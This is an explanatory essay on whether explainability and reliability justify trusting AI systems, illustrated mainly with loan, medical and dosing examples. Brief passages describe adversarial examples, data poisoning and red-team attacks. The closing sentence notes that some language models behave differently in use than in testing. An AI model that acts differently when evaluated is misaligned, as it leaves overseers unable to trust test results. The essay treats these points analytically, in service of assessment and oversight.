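# Explainability and reliability as grounds for trusting AI systems

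## What do trust, explainability and reliability mean for an AI system?

Banks, hospitals and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, whether a mole is cancerous, or how likely a defendant is to offend again. The people who act on these outputs usually cannot check each one, and neither can the people affected by them. They need some general ground for accepting the outputs, and the debate centers on explainability and reliability. A system is explainable if someone can describe how it arrived at its output in a way a person can follow. It is reliable if it gives adequate results across the cases people use it for. Both terms have several meanings, and so does "trust", which they are supposed to support.

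### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance, the simplest of these notions, means acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. A loan officer who turns an applicant away because the bank's software returned "refuse" relies on the software, even if she thinks poorly of it.

Most philosophers hold that trust requires more than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Trust* describes it as reliance plus what Katherine Hawley called "some extra factor". The evidence for this factor is that people feel betrayed when a friend gives away their secret, but only disappointed when an alarm clock does not ring. Annette Baier explained the difference by goodwill, since we count on the friend, but not the clock, to act out of care for us. But people also trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's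 goodwill without trusting her. Other philosophers have proposed that the extra factor is moral commitment, or the trusted person's interest in keeping up the relationship. Philosophers agree much less about what the factor is than about whether it exists.

Ryan (2020) argued in *In AI We Trust* that nobody can trust a machine, after comparing AI with three accounts of trust. On the affective account, the trusted party acts out of goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. An AI system has no feelings, so it cannot have these motives. On the normative account, others must be able to hold the trusted party responsible for a breach, and a program cannot be held responsible for what it does. On the rational account, trust is a calculated prediction that the other party will perform. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan considers it reliance rather than trust because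 it leaves no room for betrayal. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) illustrates this by asking what it would mean to feel betrayed by your car. Ryan also worried that calling machines trustworthy lets the companies behind them avoid responsibility.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a different view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google. They argue that a trustworthy AI source of knowledge needs demonstrated competence, claims laid out so that others can prove them wrong, and conduct such as honesty about the limits of its knowledge. They hold that a system which reliably behaves this way does the job of an honest expert, whatever its internal states. Ryan could accept that a system has all these properties and still call it reliable rather than trustworthy.

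Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the positions in between. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say that a doctor trusts a diagnostic system, in a modest sense, once she relies on it without monitoring it. This definition is too broad, since people also rely on lamps without monitoring them. Margit Sutrop thinks that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that build and run it. Her view keeps responsibility with people and institutions, as Ryan wants, though developers cannot always foresee what a system will do once it has learned from data. Ryan and the defenders of trust in AI disagree about who has let the user down when a system fails. For someone deciding whether to use a system, this disagreement matters less than it may seem, because the defenders all require the system to be reliable and Ryan does not object to reliable AI.

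Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, although she was not trustworthy. Prejudice can also lead people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it. An AI system is trustworthy if it and its operators have the properties that would justify trusting it, and a user's confidence in the system is not evidence that they do.

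### Written rules and trained networks

The older way to automate a loan decision is to use a symbolic system, which stores knowledge as statements people can read, such as "IF income is below 20,000 AND debts are above 5,000 THEN refuse", and applies them step by step. Anyone who doubts a decision can trace the rules that produced it. But a system can be explainable without being predictable. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through positions and scored them by criteria its programmers could inspect. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes it as a system whose moves its designers could not fully predict but could readily understand afterwards.

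A neural network gets its behaviour from examples. It has many small units, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. Suppose one unit receives a loan applicant's income, 0.4, and her existing debts, 0.9, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The unit multiplies each number by a weight, say 1.0 for income and −0.5 for debt, and adds the results: 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this sum, z, into a number between 0 and 1, here 0.49, which the bank takes as the probability that she will repay.

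Suppose this applicant is in the bank's records and did repay. The right answer was 1, so the unit was off by 0.51. Training changes each weight by a small step that reduces the error. Under the usual measure of error for yes-or-no outcomes, the change equals a chosen step size times the error times that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on income rises to 1.02 and the weight on debt to −0.45, which raises the applicant's score from 0.49 to 0.50. Training repeats this over thousands of past loans until the errors stop shrinking.

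Real networks arrange units in layers, with the outputs of one layer feeding into the next. A network that reads handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel, passes numbers through several "hidden" layers, and outputs a digit. The training records contain the right final answer but not the right output for each hidden unit. Backpropagation therefore starts from the error at the output and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change that error. Each weight w then becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the measure of error and η is the step size. "Deep learning" is the training of networks with more than one hidden layer.

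The training procedure is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program backpropagation themselves. But nobody can follow the finished network. The single unit above is still readable, since income counts for the applicant and debt counts against her. A hidden unit, though, responds to some mixture of everything in the layer before it, and later units respond to mixtures of those mixtures. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) identifies two obstacles to understanding such a network. It contains too many numbers for a person to hold in mind at once, and its weights have no meaning of their own. Training adjusted the weights to make the errors small, and no programmer assigned "burden of debt" to any of them.

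### Opaque to whom?

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Most of this literature starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another.

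Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks an explanation for a decision. Under shallow opacity, the customer does not know why the bank refused her, but the bank knows or could find out. Under standard opacity, the bank's own analysts do not know either, which is the usual "black box" complaint about neural networks. Under deep opacity, no analyst could know, even after everyone's best efforts. A bank can end shallow opacity by telling the customer what it knows, and if it doesn't, the obstacle is power rather than technology. Standard opacity requires research, but research would not resolve deep opacity, if Müller is right that it exists.

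### One refused loan, four kinds of answer

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a woman a loan, and she asks why.

Transparency is access to a system's workings, data or use, whether or not anyone understands what is disclosed. The bank could provide it by sending the woman the program code, the training data and every weight in the network, and she would still understand no more than before. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) notes that deep networks are fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense, since the whole formula is open to view. In general, however, no one can read the formula as a statement about borrowers and debts. Many writers use "transparency" more broadly, to include understanding. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, for example, distinguishes knowledge of how an algorithm works as a whole, of how the code carries it out, and of what happened in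 a particular run on particular data. The woman's question is mostly about the third kind.

The bank might instead replace the network with a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts 10 for each missed payment, and refuse anyone who scores below 50. The applicant scored 44, and she can see that one fewer missed payment would have put her above the cutoff. A scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read and follow its structure. She needs no separate explanation because she can read the model that produced the decision.

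Most work in explainable AI instead keeps the network and adds a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One widely used method, LIME, fits a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour around a single case. Another, Quantitative Input Influence, measures how much each input affected the result. Durán and Pozzi describe its use on "Mr. X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam whom a classifier had labelled a low earner despite 14,000 dollars in capital gains. Only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above 10,000 dollars had low incomes, so the output looked suspicious. The analysis attributed it mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin. For the refused loan, such a method might return "debts too high".

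But the network may have reacted to the woman's postcode, where people tend to have debts, rather than to her debts themselves. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed, and a post-hoc explanation can sound sensible without being faithful. Schuster and Boge trace this risk to how the methods work. Many of them observe only inputs and outputs, so an explanation may reflect correlations in the data, or quirks of the method, rather than the network's computation. Making an explanation easier to understand can also make it less faithful. The most faithful account of a network is a complete description of it, which is what the woman started with, and every simplification leaves something out. An account of her refusal alone can be simpler than an account of how the network treats all applicants, but she can learn little from it about anyone else's case.

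People use "explainable" both for interpretable models and for opaque models with a post-hoc method attached. This is unfortunate, because only an interpretable model guarantees that the explanation matches the decision. Even a faithful explanation may not give someone refused by a bank what she wants. Müller observes that a person who asks "why?" about such a decision wants a justification as well as a cause. If the true answer is "your postcode", the bank has explained the refusal and given her grounds to contest it.

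### Three things that "reliable" can mean

In the ordinary sense, a reliable loan system gives the right answer for most of the applicants the bank actually assesses. This kind of reliability comes in degrees and allows for some mistakes. Computational reliabilism, the position that belief in an output is justified if a reliable computational process produced it, uses the word in this sense. Whether a system is reliable therefore depends on who the applicants are. A network that did well on salaried borrowers in a boom may do badly on the self-employed in a recession, and a test score from the boom will not show this. The problem is acute for general-purpose AI models. Computer Weekly quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report on an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

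Engineers may also expect a reliable system to withstand deliberate attack, which they usually call robustness. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. In lending, a broker might discover that splitting one debt into two changes the answer from "refuse" to "accept". The bank's network could be right about nearly every honest application and still get this one wrong, because ordinary test data contain few applications designed to fool it.

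Stephen Grossberg, who originated a family of neural networks called adaptive resonance theory, uses "reliable" in a different sense, to mean that a system keeps what it learned while learning something new. This property is better called memory stability. If a bank retrains its car-loan network on mortgages, the network may become worse at car loans, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network whose weights never change after training cannot forget in this way, but it may still be inaccurate or easy to fool.

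### Explainable but wrong, opaque but right

An AI system can be explainable without being reliable. Durán and Pozzi imagine a system that classifies a mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it meets conditions such as being asymmetrical and wider than 6 millimetres. Any patient could follow that rule, but it would miss some melanomas that are smaller than 6 millimetres and misclassify some harmless moles that are larger and asymmetrical. A patient who reads the rule can learn why she got her result, but not whether it is correct.

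AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the opposite case. It used deep neural networks and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. People could judge its reliability by counting its wins, even though they couldn't tell from the networks' weights why it preferred one move to another. Evidence of reliability is easy to collect in Go because the rules never change and every game ends with a clear winner. It is harder to collect in lending, because a bank has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

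Reliability does not establish trustworthiness either. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Durán and Pozzi accept that it is reliable but say that no court should trust it, because a judge who sentenced people by the curve of their nose would violate their rights. Calling it reliable probably concedes too much, since a score on one collection of photographs does not measure how well the network would do on the people who come before a court. But their objection would hold even at 99 per cent accuracy, because defendants would still be sentenced for their faces.

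## Which criteria for trustworthy AI have been proposed, and how do they overlap?

A face classifier can be accurate and still be unsuitable for use in court, so a trustworthy system must meet criteria other than reliability. Researchers, governments and standards bodies have published many lists of such criteria since 2016. The lists use many of the same terms, but the same term often refers to different requirements in different lists.

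### From one criterion to many

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA sought machine-learning techniques that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. It had in mind end users who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of the software's recommendations to pursue.

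DARPA defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterize its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). This requires much more than a reason for each output. A loan officer using such a system would know why it refused one applicant, and also that it performs poorly for self-employed applicants. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. Early symbolic systems could print a trace of every inference step, but users still did not get the understanding they needed.

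DARPA funded 11 teams to build explainable systems and one more to study how people explain things to each other. It expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so it backed several strategies. Some teams modified deep networks to learn features that people recognize, some built models that are readable from the start, and some fitted a readable approximation to a black box, as LIME does.

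Gunning (2016), the programme's manager, presented questions a user might ask a system in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders. They included why it acted as it did and not otherwise, when it succeeds and fails, how to correct its errors, and "When can I trust you?" The questions about success, failure and trust concern reliability, and a good record of tests might answer them better than an explanation. Gunning proposed to judge explanations by their effect on users, including whether users found them clear, could predict the system's behaviour, did their own task better and trusted the system appropriately. Gunning did not include faithfulness as a separate measure, although a user who can predict a system has presumably learned something true about it.

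Another group of researchers focused on the people whom software judges rather than the people who use it. Their main conference, on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, first met in New York in 2018. Typical cases were COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will offend again, and an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men. In *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI*, the report of a 2024 seminar, Belle, Chockler and colleagues observe that most work in this field has dealt with fairness, apparently because it is easier to define precisely than accountability or transparency.

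Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, connected the two lines of work in a survey of about 400 publications. They thought DARPA's description of its goal was incomplete because it mentions understanding and trust but not other reasons for wanting explanations, such as fairness. They also defined a model as explainable to a particular audience if it gives details or reasons that make clear to that audience how it works.

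In their survey of explainable AI, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort the purposes of explanation into nine goals: trustworthiness, causality, transferability to new problems, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. They cite more than a hundred works that sought information, mostly about a model's inner relations, but only nine for trustworthiness and one for privacy. Few of the researchers in the survey gave trust as their purpose, although people often justify explainable AI by its contribution to trust.

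The survey also lists explainability as one part of "responsible AI", along with fairness, accountability, privacy, security and benefit to society. It cites another team's review of 32 published sets of AI principles, in which 28 sets included explainability and 26 of those 28 also included fairness.

### Four official lists

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) say that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. According to the text reproduced on The IT Law Wiki, each is necessary but none is sufficient. The High-Level Expert Group that wrote the guidelines adopted four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". It turned these into seven requirements, which *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists as accountability, transparency, fairness, human agency and oversight, technical robustness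 and safety, proper handling of private and other data, and the well-being of society. The EU's AI Act later made these requirements legal duties for "high-risk" systems, those used for purposes that affect people's safety or rights.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI a month after the guidelines appeared. The five principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The latest revision, in May 2024, added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD addresses the principles to "AI actors", meaning the people and organizations that build, deploy or operate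 AI, not to the models themselves.

The main American list is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* describes seven characteristics. The first is validity and reliability, meaning that the system does what its intended use requires and keeps doing it. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST is revising version 1.0, which is still the current text. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 explains fairness partly in terms of equity, so the entry on fairness may change.

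*Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), an information technology vocabulary from two international standards bodies, gives a more general definition of trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It lists 15 characteristics as examples, and neither fairness nor explainability is among them. The vocabulary is current but under review. Under this definition, whether a loan system is trustworthy depends on whose expectations count. Shareholders may expect few defaults, while applicants expect equal treatment. Fairness matters only if some stakeholder expects it. Anyone who claims that a system meets an expectation must have objective evidence.

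The table compares these lists with the principles in the 2019 survey. "Under" means that a list covers the criterion within a broader heading.

| Criterion | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | European Commission | OECD | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Yes | As "explicability" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Under human rights | Yes | No |
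| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Under robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | No | Under robustness | Under robustness | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Under human rights | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | No | Yes | Under human rights | No | As "controllability" |
| Benefit to society | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

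Transparency, accountability and privacy appear in every column. Only the standards bodies' lists have a separate entry for reliability, even though philosophers who disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine agree that it should be reliable.

### What the criteria demand, and of whom

Fairness requires that a system not disadvantage people because of their sex, ethnicity or another protected characteristic. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe three statistical tests of fairness, and a model can pass one but fail another. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay. In both groups, the bank's model approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. The model passes the separation test, which requires equal error rates across groups.

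The model approves 76 applicants from group A, of whom 72 will repay, and 55 from group B, of whom 45 will repay. It fails independence, which requires equal approval rates. It also fails sufficiency, which requires approved applicants from both groups to be equally likely to repay, because 95 per cent of those approved in A will repay, compared with 82 per cent in B. A model generally cannot pass all three tests at once.

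The tests also need different data. The bank can compare approval rates immediately, and it can check sufficiency once the approved loans have been repaid or have defaulted. It cannot check separation directly, because it never learns which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Some unfairness lies outside the model. NIST points out that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, a problem that only the institution running it can fix.

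Accountability is mainly a demand on people and organizations. ISO/IEC defines "accountable" as "answerable for actions, decisions, and performance". According to the 2019 survey, the EU's expert group wanted organizations to allow audits, report and reduce harms, document trade-offs, and compensate or otherwise help people a system has treated unjustly. Systems that affect fundamental rights should have an outside auditor. The auditor could sample disputed refusals and check whether the bank can produce the records, name someone who answers for each decision, and reverse the mistaken ones.

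A secure system resists deliberate, unauthorized attempts to damage it. NIST mentions adversarial examples, data poisoning (corrupting the training data), and the theft of models or data. A model may be vulnerable to adversarial examples however well the bank guards its computers, while preventing theft is largely the bank's job. The usual test is to hire people to attack the system. If they fail, the bank learns that those attacks do not work, but a cleverer attacker may still succeed.

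Under the OECD's transparency principle, organizations should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, describe its capabilities and limits, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the output. Where "feasible and useful", they should also describe in plain language the data and factors behind a decision. If a bank uses AI to assess applicants, an inspector can check whether it has published all this. But the inspector would have to show the information to some refused applicants to find out whether it helps them tell what to contest.

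ISO/IEC uses an engineering definition of reliability, the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Under this definition, a bank that calls its loan model reliable must also say what the model is required to do, for how long and under what conditions. For example, the bank could claim that fewer than 5 per cent of the salaried borrowers the model approves this year will default within two years, which can be tested. The bank must also decide what counts as a failure, since any lending model will make some mistakes. NIST recommends that organizations use test data that represent the expected conditions of use, separate the results for different parts of the data where appropriate, and keep monitoring the system after deployment.

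### Which criteria are ends?

Some of these criteria matter for their own sake, and others because they help to secure something else. One test is whether a criterion would still matter if everyone knew that the system met all the others. If the public already knew that the bank's model was accurate, secure and fair, there would be little reason to publish its code, so transparency is mostly a means. Fairness is an end, because discrimination would still wrong the applicants even if the model was accurate, secure and open to inspection. Safety and privacy are also ends.

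Reliability is harder to classify because it is valuable only if the task is worth doing, as the face classifier shows. Accountability is both a means and an end. The prospect of an audit gives a bank a reason to prevent mistakes, but the bank also owes a remedy to the people it has wronged, whether or not this improves its next decision. The lists differ most on explainability. DARPA wanted explanations to help users trust and manage systems appropriately, while the EU's experts treated explicability as an ethical principle in its own right, alongside fairness and the prevention of harm.

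Transparency can also help show whether a system has other desirable properties. NIST grants that a transparent system may be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but says it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. This is true if "opaque" means that outsiders cannot see the records, but less convincing if it means that nobody can follow the network's computation. An auditor can calculate approval rates for two groups from a bank's loan decisions alone, and count defaults, without knowing what any hidden unit does. NIST writes that "accountability presupposes transparency", and the transparency an auditor needs first is access to data, decisions and outcomes.

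An approval rate can show that two groups fare differently but not which input is responsible, and explanations can help identify that input. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe using explanation methods to discover that a permitted input, such as a postcode, stands in for a protected one. This works only if the explanation is faithful to the model, so the auditor would need to confirm the finding, for instance by changing the postcode and checking whether the output changes.

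### The same word for different demands

Some of the agreement between the lists is only in wording. In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if a person can understand it without further help. For NIST, transparency concerns how much information is available to the people who interact with a system. Publishing a neural network's weights would therefore make it more transparent in NIST's sense but not in the survey's. ISO/IEC defines transparency both as the clear and understandable presentation of information and as a property of systems that implies "openness and accountability". The second definition makes accountability part of transparency, whereas NIST treats transparency as a requirement for accountability.

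"Interpretable" causes more practical trouble because NIST and the 2019 survey define it differently. In NIST's usage, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the output means for the user. Telling the refused applicant "your debts were too high" would therefore contribute to interpretability. The 2019 survey uses the word only for a property of the model's own design, and would class the same sentence as a post-hoc explanation. If a regulator required loan systems to be interpretable, a bank following NIST might add a sentence to its letters, while a bank following the survey would have to replace its network.

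Accountability has a similar double meaning. For a computer system, ISO/IEC takes it to mean that someone can trace each action to the entity that performed it. For an organization, it means an obligation to answer for what was done. A bank that logged every action but had no complaints procedure would be accountable only in the first sense.

### Can anyone rank or measure the criteria?

These lists do not specify how much accuracy a bank may give up for fairness. Such conflicts between criteria are common. NIST notes that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, and the 2019 survey warns that explaining a model's inner relations can expose the data it learned from. NIST also concedes that measuring a trade-off does not show how to resolve it. Belle and colleagues add that existing regulations are vague and depend on human interpretation, but that something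 may be lost when engineers replace them with quantities. In the loan example, a bank that defined fairness as separation could report a perfect fairness score while approving far fewer people from one group.

NIST says that the right balance depends on the use, and that people should choose it openly and justify their choice. It would be odd to weigh privacy and accuracy in the same way for cancer diagnosis and film recommendations. But under this approach, two banks could make opposite choices about the same kind of loan and both claim to have followed the framework. The EU's experts are somewhat stricter. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, they require whoever makes a trade-off to document it, answer for it and keep reviewing it. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the organization should not use the system in that form.

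The lists also partly rank their criteria. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, so transparency cannot make up for a system that does not work. It adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Read literally, this means that extra accuracy can never compensate for unfairness, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's advice to balance the characteristics against one another. The two statements are compatible if each criterion has a minimum level and people make trade-offs only above it.

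Ferrario and Hatherley develop an approach of this kind for systems that are updated. They would describe a system by a "trustworthiness profile", which covers more than its performance. Changes beyond set limits would need escalation, and lower thresholds would determine when to tell users about a change. Suppose an update raises the bank's accuracy from 91 to 92 per cent but widens the gap in approval rates between two groups from 3 to 6 percentage points. If the limit for the gap is 5 points, the bank must hold back the update despite the gain in accuracy.

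This makes the criteria measurable, but someone still has to choose the limit of 5 points and decide that approval rates are the right thing to compare. Both are judgments about fairness that no measurement of the model can settle. Writing them down lets an auditor check whether the bank kept to the limit, and lets an applicant argue that the limit should have been lower.

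## Can a record of correct results justify trust without an explanation?

On 20 February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One was an AI system that cured 90 per cent of its patients but could not explain how it worked. The other was a human who cured 80 per cent. According to *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, he then asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

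Hinton apparently expected people to say no. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he points out that people, much like a neural network, can read a handwritten number without being able to explain how. In *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* (2021), the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates reports that most replies on Twitter opposed the AI surgeon. He objects that Hinton left out the best option, a human surgeon with AI support, and that no rational person would decide based on an average without knowing how it was calculated. But if the figures are sound and there are only two surgeons, the patient has to decide whether a better record can make up for a missing explanation.

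### Justification from outside the system

Computational reliabilism is the most developed argument that a record of correct results can justify trust without an explanation. A mathematician can justify a theorem by checking every step of the proof, but nobody can check every step of a large computation, so reliabilists look for justification outside it. They follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bird-watchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert recognizes the bird. For a reliabilist, only the expert's belief is justified, even though she could not describe what her brain did.

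Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán later extended it to machine learning. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma imagine "dose-AI", a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their example, a doctor is justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI gets doses right most of the time.

Durán and Formanek also distinguish reliability from luck:

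P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

Two systems might each have calculated 20 correct doses, one because it works and the other by chance. Their records are identical, but the first is more likely to get the next 20 right. This difference in likelihood does not establish how often a system must be right to count as reliable, and being right most of the time would be a poor standard for calculating chemotherapy doses.

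Durán writes in *Beyond transparency* that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He uses reliability to mean a system's propensity to be right over a suitable range of cases, including new ones. A track record is evidence of that propensity, but weak evidence if it is short or if the cases were unusual.

On Goldman's view, a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and want people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, as Schmidt and Blatt explain in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026). The doctor does not have to explain why dose-AI chose 50 milligrams rather than 60, but she needs a reason for relying on dose-AI.

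### What counts as evidence of reliability?

Durán and Formanek call such reasons reliability indicators and describe four. The first is verification and validation. Verification compares a program's calculations with known solutions, and validation compares its results with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects something central to the model or only a poor simplification. The third is the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations of the same methods. Durán's example of a failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. The fourth indicator is the judgment of experts.

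Durán now sorts indicators of reliability into three broader types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and data handling. The second is scientific practice, which concerns whether developers have built accepted concepts and theories into the system. The third, which he calls the social construction of reliability, includes the debate, replication and clinical trials through which a community accepts or rejects the results.

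He illustrates all three with BenevolentAI, a system that searches a graph of relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. The search method had worked well elsewhere, and the graph drew on published biology and medicine. Other doctors then objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which is especially dangerous for people with poor immune systems. The researchers largely accepted this, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. This history gives good reason to believe in baricitinib as a treatment, but a single success is much weaker evidence of how often the system's suggestions succeed.

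None of this evidence requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Jongsma add that seeing inside the program would help less than people expect, because if a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a scorecard that the doctor can read for herself. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism does not require it, then call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. It would be more consistent to treat an explanation as one indicator of reliability among several. Even then, someone has to know how the developers designed dose-AI, or nobody could tell whether it uses accepted pharmacology.

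The network that sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" is a problem for Durán's wider list of indicators. Its creators retrained it on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell from about 95 to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original score did not come from memorizing noise. Durán still calls the network unreliable in *Beyond transparency* because no theory of crime supports its categories, although he and Pozzi grant its reliability elsewhere. If "reliable" means usually right, the lack of a theory cannot by itself make a system unreliable. It does give people less reason to expect the same score on other photographs.

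### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted treatments because of their record of results. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote his examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if it puts patients at risk by favoring less accurate models without firm assurance of an offsetting benefit to them.

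Hatherley and colleagues accept that these examples count against banning opaque systems, but the examples don't show that an explanation is worthless when one is available. Their main reply is that an accurate system may not make patients healthier. A network might detect more cancers than doctors do, but patients would gain nothing if their doctors distrusted and ignored its outputs. Clinicians also want different things from such systems. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted the software only to point out suspicious regions for them to examine, and did not need it to be very accurate.

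Accurate diagnoses do not guarantee better health, but a better trial could show whether a system improves patients' health even if no one can explain how it works. Doctors accept lithium because of its effects on patients. A similar trial of a diagnostic system would compare patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors do not. If doctors ignored or misread the system, the results would reflect that. If patients still did better with the opaque system than with a readable one, London's conclusion would hold.

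*Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of intensive care in 24 countries, quotes a physician who would be comfortable using an unexplained system given evidence that it works. Another interviewee expected people to be happy with a black box until it stopped working or someone used it for cases it wasn't intended for. Both dangers limit what a record of correct results can establish.

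### How long must the record be?

Suppose dose-AI has calculated n doses without a dangerous error, and let p be its true rate of such errors. If the cases are independent, the probability of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean results, the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. To say the same of a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean results, which would take more than eight years at ten patients a day. If one dangerous error occurred, the hospital would need about 47,000 results in total.

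Hinton's comparison requires much less evidence. With 400 patients for each surgeon, a gap between 90 and 80 per cent would be four times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. A hospital could establish fairly quickly that one surgeon is better on average, but would still know little about that surgeon's rarest and worst mistakes.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the system does not change, that someone notices every error, and that future cases resemble past ones. An update to dose-AI, for example, would weaken the evidence from all the doses it had already calculated. The rule also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in testing, which is not true of some language models.

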